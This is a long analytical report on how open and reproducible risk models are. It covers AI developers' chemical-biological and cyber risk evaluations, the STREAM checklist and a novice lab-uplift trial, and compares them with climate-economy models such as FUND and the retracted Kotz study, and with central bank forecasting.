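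Some published evidence suggests the opposite. In a defensive exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepts that the generalists largely closed the gap. This result deserves some weight because CB-2 is about replacing specialists, but there were only five teams, and matching an ordinary specialist is not the same as matching a world leader.

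The experts also worked mostly with the earlier snapshot that lacked safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses they found are somewhat more pronounced in that snapshot than in the finished AI model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. An outsider would need both versions to measure the difference.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes further numbers that Anthropic reported for Mythos 5.2. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the AI model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold but complains that Anthropic has not said what number would have crossed it. The complaint is fair, because a reader who repeated the exercise and got 5 out of 10 and 30 working days could not tell from anything Anthropic has published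 whether the finding should change.

Anthropic also relies on comparisons with earlier AI models. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, it argues partly that the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had compared with Mythos 5 in the same way. Even if each comparison is correct, a series of modest improvements can add up to a large one.

Outsiders examined some of Anthropic's claims before release, but not this one. For Mythos 5.1, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) received ten business days of access, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It assessed the model's ability to do AI research. METR wrote the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit it before METR approved the final text. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) tested an early snapshot, and its published observations date from almost seven weeks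 before the release.

*Review of the CB risk determination* agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2, but criticizes how Anthropic reached that conclusion. It notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and calls it highly concerning that Anthropic did not ask any third party to check the biology finding. It proposes giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data and the right to ask follow-up questions, as the biosecurity group SecureBio had for one of Anthropic's risk reports. Controlled access suits this problem well because the material readers most need would also be the most dangerous to publish.

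### A standard for reporting tests

Developers could disclose much more without publishing anything hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a checklist for this, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), with 28 criteria in six categories and worked examples of good reporting. They argue that reports on chemical and biological tests often contain too little information for third parties to vouch for the tests' quality.

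A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applies the checklist to three developers' reports from spring 2025, all written before the checklist existed. It notes that several developers already share many details with selected outside bodies, such as national AI safety institutes. Public reporting would let many more experts look for mistakes.

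The first version of STREAM concentrates on benchmarks, where reporting is easiest to standardize. For Mythos 5.1, better benchmark reporting would have helped readers judge, for example, whether a million tokens was enough. It would have helped less with the expert ratings that the finding mostly depends on. A good STREAM score would be evidence of careful reporting, but only indirect evidence that the result is correct.

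### From test scores to estimated harm

Even a perfectly reproducible evaluation gives only a score. Murray, Quarks and colleagues, many of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, tried to turn scores into estimates of harm in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They built nine risk models, each for a different kind of cyberattack, and expressed the risk as expected economic damage per year. In simplified form, each model calculates

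H = N × A × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, A the number of attempts each makes in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from one success.

In a hypothetical case, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed and each success causes $1 million in damage, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attackers by 20%, the attempts per attacker by 50%, the success rate from 2% to 3% and the damage per success by 10%, the total becomes $59.4 million. That is almost three times as much, although no single factor grew by more than half.

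The chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage an attacker has to get through. If there are five independent stages, an attack succeeds 3.1% of the time when each stage has a 50% chance of success, and 7.8% of the time when each has a 60% chance. An expert who slightly overestimates the chance at every stage will therefore greatly overestimate the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

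The work has six steps, and outsiders can repeat some of them much more easily than others.

| Step | What Murray and colleagues used | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the scenarios | Nine kinds of attack, refined with four cybersecurity experts | Others could reasonably choose differently |
| Divide each attack into stages | MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods | Mostly, though someone must select the relevant stages |
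| Estimate the harm without AI | Threat reports, past cases and one expert reviewer per model | Partly, where the records are public |
| Choose measures of AI ability | Two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench | Yes for the scores, less so for the choice |
| Estimate how each score changes N, A, P and D | Human experts for one model, simulated experts at larger scale | No for the human judgements |
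| Combine the estimates | Repeated random sampling | Yes, given the estimates and code |

The fifth step matters most. For one of the nine risk models, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI with various benchmark scores would change each factor, and gave ranges to show their uncertainty. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated again, a procedure called a Delphi study. In the sixth step, a computer draws a value for each factor from an expert's ranges, calculates the damage, and repeats this many times to get a spread of results. Anyone who uses the same ranges can get practically the same spread, but nine different experts might give different ranges even if the code is published.

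The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This is awkward for regulators, who mostly want to know about AI models more capable than the ones experts have already seen in use.

Human experts are slow and expensive, so Murray and colleagues also used AI models to simulate them. The models' probabilities were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the increases in quantities were often smaller, which lowered the total risk estimate. Their estimates also expressed more certainty. In December 2025 the researchers planned to publish the code and prompts soon. Others could then repeat this part of the fifth step, at least while the same AI model remains available. But if the simulation underestimates the number of attackers, a rerun will reproduce the underestimate.

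In seven of the nine risk models, the AI of the time raised the estimated harm. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions yet, but they argue for publishing them because specific numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. If one expert thinks AI will raise the number of attackers by 20% and another thinks it will triple the number, their totals will differ by a factor of 2.5 even if they agree on everything else, and both can look for evidence about attackers. If they had only called the risk "moderate" or "high", they might never have found the source of the dispute. Publishing the numbers is therefore useful even though nobody can reproduce the judgements behind them.

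### Testing an assumption in the laboratory

Experiments can replace some of this guesswork. A common assumption in biological risk models is that AI makes novices much better at laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomized trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

The researchers gave 77 participants leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their safety filters were switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory over eight weeks, with no instruction beyond safety and a short introduction to using AI. The main outcome was whether participants completed three tasks that resemble steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells,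 assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference far too small to mean anything. Other results suggested a modest benefit from AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. AI users also generally got further through the tasks, even when they did not finish. An analysis that the researchers added afterwards, pooling all the tasks, put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

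Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%, so a risk model that used 27% for this kind of work would need correcting. But the predictions also implied that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial can't rule that out. So few people in either group succeeded that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

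The result has other limits as an input to a risk model. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers separated and simplified some of the steps, so completing the tasks does not show that someone could build a weapon. The participants were also not a sample of determined attackers. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image for the AI to examine, and more practised users might have got more help from it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

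The trial is unusually open. The researchers registered their plan in advance, published the analysis code, and disclosed the changes they made, including a less strict definition of success in producing the virus, which they set before learning who was in which group. Repeating the experiment would take time, another laboratory, about 150 more volunteers, and AI models with their filters off, which requires the developers' help. The original laboratory work ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared the following February. By that September, Anthropic was assessing AI models several generations newer, so a regulator using the trial would have to judge how far its result still applied.

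## What did opening climate-economy models change?

Access to code and data helped economists find weaknesses in a climate model that the US government used, and an error in a study that central banks used. It did not end the disagreement about how much climate change will cost. Climate-economy models are a good comparison for AI risk models because both use a long chain of assumptions to estimate harm, and governments have to act before anyone can know whether the estimates are right.

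### How the models put a price on warming

An integrated assessment model represents the economy, energy use and the climate together. Three small ones, DICE, FUND and PAGE, estimate the damage from emissions. They start from economic growth and the emissions it causes, calculate the resulting warming, and convert that into lost income. To price one ton of carbon dioxide, an economist runs a model twice, the second time with an extra ton of emissions, and adds up the difference in damage over all later years, giving distant years less weight. The total is the social cost of carbon, which US agencies have used to judge whether a rule that cuts emissions is worth its cost.

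*Climate damages in the FUND model* (Ackerman and Munitz, 2011) reports that a US government working group used all three models in 2009 and arrived at $21 a ton. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Costs of Inaction* reports that FUND alone gave only $6, or about six cents on a gallon of gasoline.

The models behind the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, are much larger. GCAM, MESSAGE and REMIND, for example, represent energy systems in detail. Modellers usually give them a limit on warming or on total emissions, then calculate how the world could stay within it and what that would cost. Their results depend heavily on assumptions about technology, while those of the small models depend heavily on the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost output. A simple damage function is

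D = a × T^b

where D is the share of output lost, T is the warming in degrees Celsius, and a and b are numbers the modeller chooses. Suppose the modeller sets b at 2 and chooses a so that 2°C of warming costs 1% of output. Warming of 4°C then costs 4%. If b is 3 and the loss at 2°C is still 1%, warming of 4°C costs 8%. At 1.5°C the two versions differ by only about 0.14 percentage points, so evidence from the warming that has already happened can hardly show which is right.

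Real damage functions are more complicated but can be just as sensitive. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for its members. In November 2024 it adopted a new damage function and updated its other data. The projected loss of world output in 2050, which depends on climate policy, rose from 2–5% to 7–15% (NGFS, 2024). Most of the increase in damage from gradual climate change came from one assumption, that a climate shock keeps reducing output for up to ten years.

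### Opening the black box

Economists who disagreed about climate-economy models once had trouble running each other's. After the Stern Review, a report to the British government on the costs of climate change, William Nordhaus, who created the DICE model, objected to the Review's discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than a present one. Den Besten's *Towards a Knowledge Commons for Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* recounts that Nordhaus had no access to the Review's model and had to make his argument with a different one. Another dispute was about whether IPCC projections should compare countries' incomes at market exchange rates or adjusted for local prices. Both sides relied on simplified versions of the models instead of running the originals.

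*Transparency, trust, and integrated assessment models* (Robertson, 2021) reports that critics have complained for about two decades that modellers conceal value judgements and uncertainty inside climate-economy models. In 2017 the IPCC held a meeting of modellers, other researchers and users, partly to open the "black box" of these models. The fullest account of what followed, *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* by Skea, Shukla and colleagues, comes from insiders. Skea and Shukla co-chaired the IPCC working group that relies most on the models.

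The IPCC does not run models itself, so it needed the cooperation of the teams that do. By February 2021 those teams had documented 15 models on a shared wiki and written short reference cards for others. The developers of GCAM, MESSAGE, REMIND and another model, TIMES, had released their code and training material. The IPCC put the scenarios it assessed in a public database, and it chose some published critics of the models as authors of the chapter that discusses them. Skea and colleagues give a frank account of how much outsiders could see by then:

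| Part of the model | How open it was in 2021 |
|---|---|
| Structure, such as which industries it covers | Generally well documented on public websites |
| Equations | Mostly documented, sometimes in old publications |
| Code | Public for a few models |
| Input assumptions, such as the cost of each technology | Patchy |
| Choices about how to use the model, such as its emissions limit | Familiar to modellers, but not explained well enough to users |

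Robertson's objection concerns the input assumptions. The IPCC's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5°C drew on more than 400 scenarios from a dozen teams, and a public database held the results. But the database left out critical inputs and the documents needed to understand them, so readers could see each model's results but could not reproduce them.

For its next report the IPCC asked teams for more, including the assumed building and running costs of individual technologies and the demand for things like floor space and travel. Skea and colleagues concede that published papers still don't list all their inputs, and say the lists are too long for journals. That is a fair reason to leave them out of an article, but a team can post a file of any length on a website. Robertson is right that the missing inputs matter more than the documentation the teams added. Someone who has a model's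 equations but not its assumed price of solar power can't reproduce its results, just as someone who has the formula for training compute but not the number of tokens can't calculate the compute.

Skea and colleagues also propose ways to judge whether the reforms have worked. Most involve counting what modellers publish, such as documentation, data and open code. One is based on whether policymakers understand the main choices in the models. None records whether an outsider has reproduced a result or found a mistake, which would be a more direct test.

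Modellers can also check their work with less disclosure through comparison projects, in which several teams run their own models with the same assumptions about, for example, population and carbon prices. If the results still differ, the cause is probably how the teams built their models. The Energy Modeling Forum has run such comparisons since 1976. AI developers could do the same with their risk models by agreeing on one set of figures for attackers and attempts, even if each kept its code private. However, a comparison would not reveal a mistake that all the teams had made.

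### Two attacks on FUND from opposite sides

Outsiders were able to examine and modify FUND, a model developed by the economists Richard Tol and David Anthoff. Frank Ackerman and Charles Munitz added switches to the software to turn individual features on and off, and separated the total into 15 categories of damage. Ackerman and Munitz (2012) report that FUND, as the US government used it, projected a net benefit from climate change in agriculture. Damage in all the other categories combined was only slightly larger than this benefit, which came largely from the assumption that extra carbon dioxide helps crops grow.

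This finding explains how FUND's total could be so low and why it was sensitive to small changes in the agricultural benefit. Suppose the damage outside agriculture is $10 and the agricultural benefit is $9, which leaves a net cost of $1. Cutting the benefit by 10% raises the net cost to $1.90. Nobody could have learned about this sensitivity from the published figure of $6 a ton.

The critics also found oddities in FUND's equations. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, the model's ideal temperature for farming could be 17°C above historical levels, and one calculation came close to dividing by zero. Dividing by a number near zero can turn a tiny change in an input into a very large change in the result, since 1 divided by 0.1 is 10 but 1 divided by 0.001 is 1,000.

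Tol did not accept the criticism, and the dispute turned personal. Ackerman's *The Tol controversy* describes it as moving from academic disagreement to a false accusation of a serious offence. Dozens of economists, including Nordhaus, signed a statement that the FUND paper was a legitimate contribution to the field. In a 2016 reply to a later critique, *Debating climate economics*, Tol wrote that Ackerman and Munitz were repeating old mistakes and had drawn attention to FUND's strengths. But the reply ends with a few improvements to FUND that their work had prompted. These changes are good evidence that the criticism was useful, because Tol had opposed it.

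Other outsiders later used FUND to argue the opposite. Dayaratna and colleagues reran it in 2020 with different inputs, including larger benefits for farming and a low estimate of how much warming carbon dioxide causes. The resulting social cost of carbon was negative until mid-century, even with a discount rate as low as 2.5% (Meyer, 2022). A negative cost means that an extra ton of emissions is a net benefit to the world. Meyer challenged the inputs, and two of the 2020 team defended them in *Reply to comment* (Dayaratna and McKitrick, 2023).

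Some critics thought FUND overestimated the benefit to farming, and others thought it underestimated it. Because both groups could work with the model, readers can trace the disagreement to two questions: how much carbon dioxide helps crops and how much it warms the planet. Those are questions for biologists and climate scientists, and access to FUND's code won't settle them. A government that publishes an AI risk model should expect people who want stricter rules and people who want looser ones to challenge its inputs in the same way. It will also need to publish its reasons for choosing those inputs, or it will be unable to defend them when someone substitutes others.

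### The error in the Uzbekistan data

The damage function that the NGFS adopted in 2024 came from a study published in Nature that April by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of Germany's Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK). The researchers compared four decades of weather and economic growth in about 1,600 regions. They projected that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049, according to Retraction Watch (2025). They made their data and code public.

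In August 2025 Nature published two critiques, the first by Solomon Hsiang and two graduate students, Tom Bearpark and Dylan Hogan. The Daily Herald reported that they had tried removing data to see how the results changed and found that one country had far too much influence. The projected loss of world output in 2100 was 62% with Uzbekistan in the data and 23% without it, according to Woodward and Ballard (2025), in *Climate Change Study Predicting Dire Economic Damage Is Retracted*.

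PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) explains that the cause was a mistake in converting currencies. For 1995 to 1999, the data on Uzbekistan used market exchange rates when they should have used purchasing power. Figures from 2000 onward came from a different source, so the country's income appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. The study treated this jump as actual growth when it estimated how weather affects growth, so its statistical method could attribute the jump to the weather.

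#### How much evidence is in 1,600 regions?

Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, wrote the second critique. Earlier studies had mostly compared countries, but Kotz and colleagues divided countries into an average of about 20 regions each. This gave them many more observations, which they treated as independent evidence even though regions of the same country tend to grow and shrink together. In *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, Schötz (2025) found that the part of growth the study's model could not explain had an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country. A correlation of 1 would mean that they moved exactly together.

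A standard formula shows why this matters. When someone estimates a simple average, n observations with a correlation of r between them carry as much information as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, the answer is 20 ÷ 13.35, or about 1.5. The study's method is more complicated than an average, but the formula gives a sense of how little the extra regions may have added.

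Schötz then reran the original study's code with groupings that allowed for the correlation. The damage under high and low emissions became statistically distinguishable in 2049 in the original study, but not before 2100 in the rerun. Schötz concluded that the study's evidence was not robust enough to inform climate policy.

#### A revision and a retraction

The authors released a revised analysis the same month. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed growth figures that spanned a change of source, added a control for long-term economic trends, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. Their estimate of the income lost by mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, while the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Because they changed the method along with the data, the revision does not isolate the effect of correcting the Uzbek data. The revised estimate is also for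 mid-century, so it does not contradict the much larger change the critics found for 2100.

Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not solved the problem, because regions can share an economy however far apart they are. The authors replied that correlations fall with distance. Schötz's published figures mostly support the objection. Across national borders, the average correlation was 0.17 for regions less than 1,000 km apart and about zero for those farther apart. Within countries, it was 0.65 for regions less than 1,000 km apart and 0.66 for those farther apart, and the 500 km limit leaves out all of the correlations in that more distant group. However, these figures come from the original model, and the revised model's added control for trends may have reduced the correlations.

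Nature decided that the changes were too large for a correction. The authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025, took full responsibility for the original oversight and said they would submit a new version (PIK, *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change*, 2025). PIK (2025) told Retraction Watch that the authors broadly agreed with the critics but still believed that climate change does substantial economic harm.

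Commentators drew different conclusions. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* argues that most journals would have accepted a correction, and that a dispute about the size of the damage does not remove the threat. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, calls the study fatally flawed and stresses that its damage estimates are not statistically different from zero once the Uzbek data are corrected. Both can be right about the statistics, because the uncertainty range around an estimate may include both zero and severe damage.

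#### What the central banks did

The NGFS warned users about the critiques in August, and about the retraction on the day it happened. Because it had documented which calculations used which damage function, it could tell users exactly which results were in doubt, so they didn't have to guess or distrust all of them. NGFS (2025) lists these results, which are estimates of physical damage, alone or combined with the costs of changing energy systems. Most results that concern only those transition costs were unaffected.

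Replacing the function took longer. NGFS (2025) promised an updated method for its next long-term scenarios, due at the end of 2026, and a new independent scientific advisory committee. The NGFS publications page showed no replacement among the releases from April to late October 2026. PIK, where the retracted study originated, is also working on the new scenarios, according to its *NGFS VI*. This suggests that few teams can do this work.

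#### How much credit openness deserves

The critics could not have done this work from the published article alone. Hsiang's team needed the data to rerun the analysis without Uzbekistan, and Schötz needed the data and preferably the code. They also had to change the analysis, because rerunning the original files would have reproduced the original numbers, including the error. A regulator that wants outsiders to find mistakes therefore has to let them alter the inputs and method.

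But openness did not ensure that the problem was found quickly, or that it would be found at all. The study passed peer review. The NGFS adopted its damage function seven months after publication, and the critiques appeared nine months after that. If the data covered about 80 countries, as 1,600 regions at 20 per country would suggest, the network could have rerun the analysis about 80 times, leaving out one country each time, before using the results in its scenarios. A reviewer with private access to the files could have run the same test, so the case is stronger evidence for giving critics the data than for giving everyone the data. Still, because the data were public, nobody had to guess in advance which critics would think to check.

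The critics could also use Nature's formal procedure for publishing critiques, and the journal's decision that a correction was not enough forced further action. A government that posts an AI risk model's code online has no such procedure unless it creates one, and its officials could ignore a critique.

Pielke describes a separate critique from an interested party, an analyst at the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for American banks. Regulated firms can help find errors because they have the money and motive to look, but they have little reason to report errors that work in their favour.

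### What open code cannot settle

The discount rate is the best-known example of a choice that stays controversial after everyone has seen it. A cost of X in t years counts today as

X ÷ (1 + r)^t

where r is the discount rate. At a rate of 5%, $1 million of damage in 100 years counts as about $7,600 today. At 2% it counts as $138,000, which is 18 times as much. Some economists base the rate on the returns that investors earn, while others derive it from an ethical view about how much the welfare of future people should count. Nobody can find the correct answer by inspecting the code.

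The discount rate also affects the emissions paths that the large models produce. Modellers often limit net emissions over the whole century, which allows higher emissions now if carbon dioxide is removed from the air later. If removing a ton costs $200 in 55 years, that counts as $14 today at a 5% rate and $67 at 2%, so a higher rate makes delay look cheaper. Skea and colleagues acknowledge criticism that teams do not document their discount rates and that scenarios with a lot of carbon removal weaken the case for cutting emissions early.

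Bistline, Budolfson and Francis (2020) argue in *Deepening transparency about value-laden assumptions in energy and environmental modelling* that publishing code and data is not enough, because policymakers often cannot read the code and may not know that an assumption is controversial. They recommend plain explanations, more involvement of people who are not modellers, and tests that show how the result changes across a range of reasonable values. They note that the scenarios in the IPCC's 1.5°C report had a public database but no such tests of the discount rate.

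They nevertheless call the debate over discounting a success. Economists and philosophers still disagree, but decades of argument have made the hidden assumptions explicit, and analysts now often report results at several discount rates. Debate about other choices is less advanced. Bistline and colleagues say modellers have no settled practice for handling uncertainty. *Assessing socioeconomic risks of climate change through integrated modelling* (Chang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) still lists uncertainty and the conversion of damage into money among the field's main problems.

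AI risk models contain similar judgements. The cyberattack models of Murray and colleagues estimate expected damage per year, so a 1% chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. A government could reasonably worry more about the first. It can publish estimates with and without extra weight on large losses, but it still has to choose one when it decides what to require of a developer.

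### Models that only their authors can run

A large model can be hard for most people to use even when its code is public. MESSAGE is open, but Skea and colleagues quote its developers' warning that running it takes subject knowledge, familiarity with certain research methods and computing skills. Den Besten, who interviewed researchers at the Austrian institute that develops it, reported that an earlier version had more than 50 pages of equations and that new users trained for weeks. Outsiders could get a copy of the code, but it was of limited use without proper documentation.

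Modellers have little incentive to fix this. Journals favour new findings, and grants usually pay for particular projects, so documentation earns a researcher little credit or money. Den Besten adds that publishing code exposes modellers to detailed attacks that take time to answer, which the dispute over FUND makes plausible.

Europe had three open energy models in 2001 and about 30 by 2017, according to Wiese's *Transparency of modelling*. Wiese argues that governments should no longer accept advice from black-box models, but also observes that many of the open models do almost the same thing as each other. Input data are harder to open than code, because they come from many sources with poor descriptions and unclear licences. As models become more detailed, policymakers find it harder to question the results. Wiese would rather see several institutions maintain shared models, with funders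 paying for upkeep and requiring open licences. For an AI risk model, the equivalent would be a budget for staff who document it, keep it running and help outsiders use it.

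## What do central bank forecasts show about accountability?

Outsiders can judge a central bank's forecasts without being able to reproduce them. The bank publishes a number for a specific date, and within a year or two everyone can see how far off it was. Critics of the retracted climate study could not do this because its damage estimates were for the middle of the century, so they had to look for mistakes in its data.

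### From model to forecast

The Bank of England's nine-member Monetary Policy Committee sets UK interest rates, aiming to keep inflation near 2%. After inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, the Bank brought in Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (2024), describes a process that takes about six weeks each quarter.

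Staff start from the previous quarter's forecast and add the latest data. For the current quarter and the next, they rely on statistical models and short-term indicators. For the rest of the three-year forecast, they use several economic models and combine the results using one called COMPASS. Staff and committee members then meet repeatedly to adjust the numbers, and the committee approves the forecast in the week before it sets interest rates.

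These adjustments can matter more than the model. By the time of the review, the Bank had stopped using COMPASS to predict how a change in interest rates would affect the economy, which is what a rate-setting committee most needs to know. Committee members also thought that inflation was feeding into wages more strongly than the models implied, so they changed the inflation and wage forecasts. The practice predates COMPASS. *The importance of interest rates in five macroeconomic models*, a Bank paper, notes that forecasters might well overwrite an earlier Bank model's equation for how the authorities set interest rates.

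The adjustments also accumulate. Suppose the model forecasts 2.0% inflation a year ahead and the committee adds 0.6 points because it expects higher wages. Next quarter, staff start from 2.6%. If new data then lower the forecast by 0.2 points and the committee adds another 0.3, the published forecast is 2.7%. An outsider with a perfect copy of the model would get 1.8% and could not tell where the other 0.9 points came from.

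The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) shows how much the adjustments matter. Staff ran COMPASS mechanically on the data available at the time of each forecast from 2015 to 2025. For wage growth a year ahead, the model's typical error was 1.9 times that of the published forecast. For growth in national output over the year to the current quarter, it was 2.8 times as large, mainly because staff used other information during the pandemic. But for inflation one to three years ahead, the model did about as well as the published forecast. That result probably overstates the model's accuracy, because staff had improved its treatment of energy after seeing how the energy crisis affected their forecasts.

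### What different central banks disclose

Central banks differ in whose forecast they publish and in what they reveal about future interest rates. Bernanke's comparison gives this picture as of 2024:

| Central bank | Forecast the public sees | Interest rates assumed in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Policymakers' individual projections, without names; the staff forecast comes out about five years later | Staff make their own forecast of rates; policymakers publish separate individual projections |
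| European Central Bank | Staff forecast, which policymakers do not formally approve | Market expectations |
| Bank of Canada | Policymakers' forecast; the staff forecast stays private | Staff estimate of future policy, unpublished |
| Norway, Sweden, New Zealand | Forecast approved by policymakers | The bank's own forecast of its rate, published |
| Bank of England | Forecast approved by the committee | Market expectations |

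The Federal Reserve's staff use a large model called FRB/US, but its equations alone would not be enough to reproduce their forecast, because the staff also use judgement, including about future interest rates and government spending. Since the forecast is published after a five-year delay, they can assume the taxes and spending they think most likely without seeming to speak for the government. Historians and economists can still check the forecast later, but by then the officials who relied on it may have left.

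The central banks of Norway, Sweden and New Zealand publish the interest rates their policymakers expect to set, which is more useful to the public than code. Readers of Bank of England forecasts have traditionally had to infer this. If the Bank assumed that interest rates would follow the path markets expected, and forecast inflation above its 2% target in two or three years, readers could guess that its policymakers thought that path was too low.

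Publishing a central bank's own interest rate path has no obvious effect on the accuracy of its inflation forecasts. From spring 2021 to autumn 2023, the typical error in one-year forecasts was 3.6 percentage points in Norway, 4.2 in New Zealand and 5.0 in Sweden, where the central banks publish their paths. It was 4.6 at the Bank of England and 5.0 at the European Central Bank, which don't publish their own. The Bank of Canada, which keeps its path private, had the smallest error, at 3.1. Six banks facing different shocks are too few to show whether publication affects accuracy, but the case for it rests more on accountability than on better forecasts.

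### The law that put the Treasury's model on public computers

Britain went much further in opening up its forecasting in the 1970s. The Treasury had published official short-term forecasts since 1968, according to *All Models are Wrong*, a paper from the British research centre CUSP. Schedule 5 of the Industry Act 1975 then required the Treasury to keep a computer model of the economy and let members of the public use it to make forecasts from their own assumptions, during office hours and for a reasonable fee.

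The Treasury also had to publish forecasts at least twice a year, with margins of error where possible. From time to time it had to analyse the errors that would have remained even if its stated assumptions had been correct. This analysis separates errors in the assumptions from errors in the model. Suppose the Treasury forecast 4% inflation on the assumption of steady oil prices, but oil prices doubled and inflation reached 9%. The Treasury would have to rerun the model with the actual oil prices. If the rerun gave 8%, oil would account for four of the five percentage points of error, and the remaining point would need another explanation.

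Ministers took some time to arrange access. In October 1975, while the bill was still before Parliament, the Treasury minister Edmund Dell said that no adequate forecasting model of the monetary sector yet existed (Hansard, 21 October 1975). By April 1976 the Treasury was negotiating with computer bureaux, companies that sold time on their machines (Hansard, 2 April 1976). By November several had signed licences, and at least one already offered the model. Members of Parliament got no special access, but they paid the Treasury a reduced royalty, like universities and other non-commercial users (Hansard, 17 November 1976).

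The act opened the model to the public, but its schedule did not require the Treasury to disclose the adjustments its staff made to the model's results using their own judgement. A member of the public could find out what the model implied about a tax cut, and could challenge a minister who claimed otherwise, but could not necessarily reproduce the official forecast.

#### Running rival models side by side

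Someone with access to only one model cannot tell whether its results are unusual. In 1983 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public research funder, set up the Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau at the University of Warwick to compare models of the British economy. According to the university's *More about the ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau*, teams with grants from the programme had to deposit current versions of their models and data. The bureau's contract also covered the Treasury's model, and the Bank of England occasionally deposited its own voluntarily.

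The bureau held the models, so it could run them itself. This is a stronger check than the climate modellers' comparison projects, where each team runs its own model and reports the results. The bureau also learned to control for differences in policy. Suppose two models estimate the effect of extra government spending, and one holds interest rates constant while the other raises them as inflation rises. The second will probably show a smaller boost to output, even if both describe households and firms the same way. If both use the same rule for setting interest rates, any remaining difference comes from how they represent the economy.

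Fisher, Tanna and colleagues (1989), in *Comparative Properties of Models of the UK Economy*, simulated six standard policy changes in five models. They traced differences in the results to the treatment of exchange rates, imports, consumer spending and the speed at which prices adjust. In a later article with the same title, Church, Mitchell and colleagues (1995) gave five models common rules for income tax and interest rates. The results still differed on several implications of the government's policy. The comparisons gave economists a short list of things to investigate and showed ministers which conclusions depended on the choice of model, although they did not produce one correct model.

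The Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau closed on 30 September 1999 because its funding ended. A consortium of the ESRC, the Treasury and the Bank of England had renewed the funding every four years at a declining level. The bureau's *Newsletter 39* (1999) reports that the ESRC moved on to a broader research programme with 18 projects. Two of the three funders also owned models that the bureau examined, which would make it awkward for any reviewer to criticise those models. A similar body for AI risk models would need funding that does not depend on the firms or agencies it checks.

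The bureau did produce people who understood official models. Of its 12 full-time researchers over the years, three were at the Bank of England by 1999, and others had gone to the Dutch central bank, the OECD and the US Congressional Budget Office. In December 2023 the ESRC commissioned a new review of British economic modelling to guide future investment. Correa-Jimenez, Davies and Siddique (2024) published the review as *Macroeconomic modelling*.

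### What Bernanke found

Bernanke's most serious criticism was of the Bank's tools. Some important software was out of date, many models were poorly maintained, and staff often had to move results from one model to another by hand. Quarterly deadlines left them little time to fix any of this. Because each forecast started from the last one, and judgement masked problems in the models, the Bank could be slow to notice that the economy had changed.

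The forecasts also rested on assumptions that the committee did not necessarily believe. In February 2021 the Bank forecast high unemployment because it assumed that the government's pandemic job-support scheme would end, although most people expected an extension. In August 2022 it forecast high inflation and a long recession because it assumed that the government would not help households with energy bills. That November it forecast another long recession, largely because it assumed market interest rates, which were higher than the rates the committee probably expected to set. The recession did not happen. The Bank was open about these assumptions each time, but many people took the forecasts as its real view of the future.

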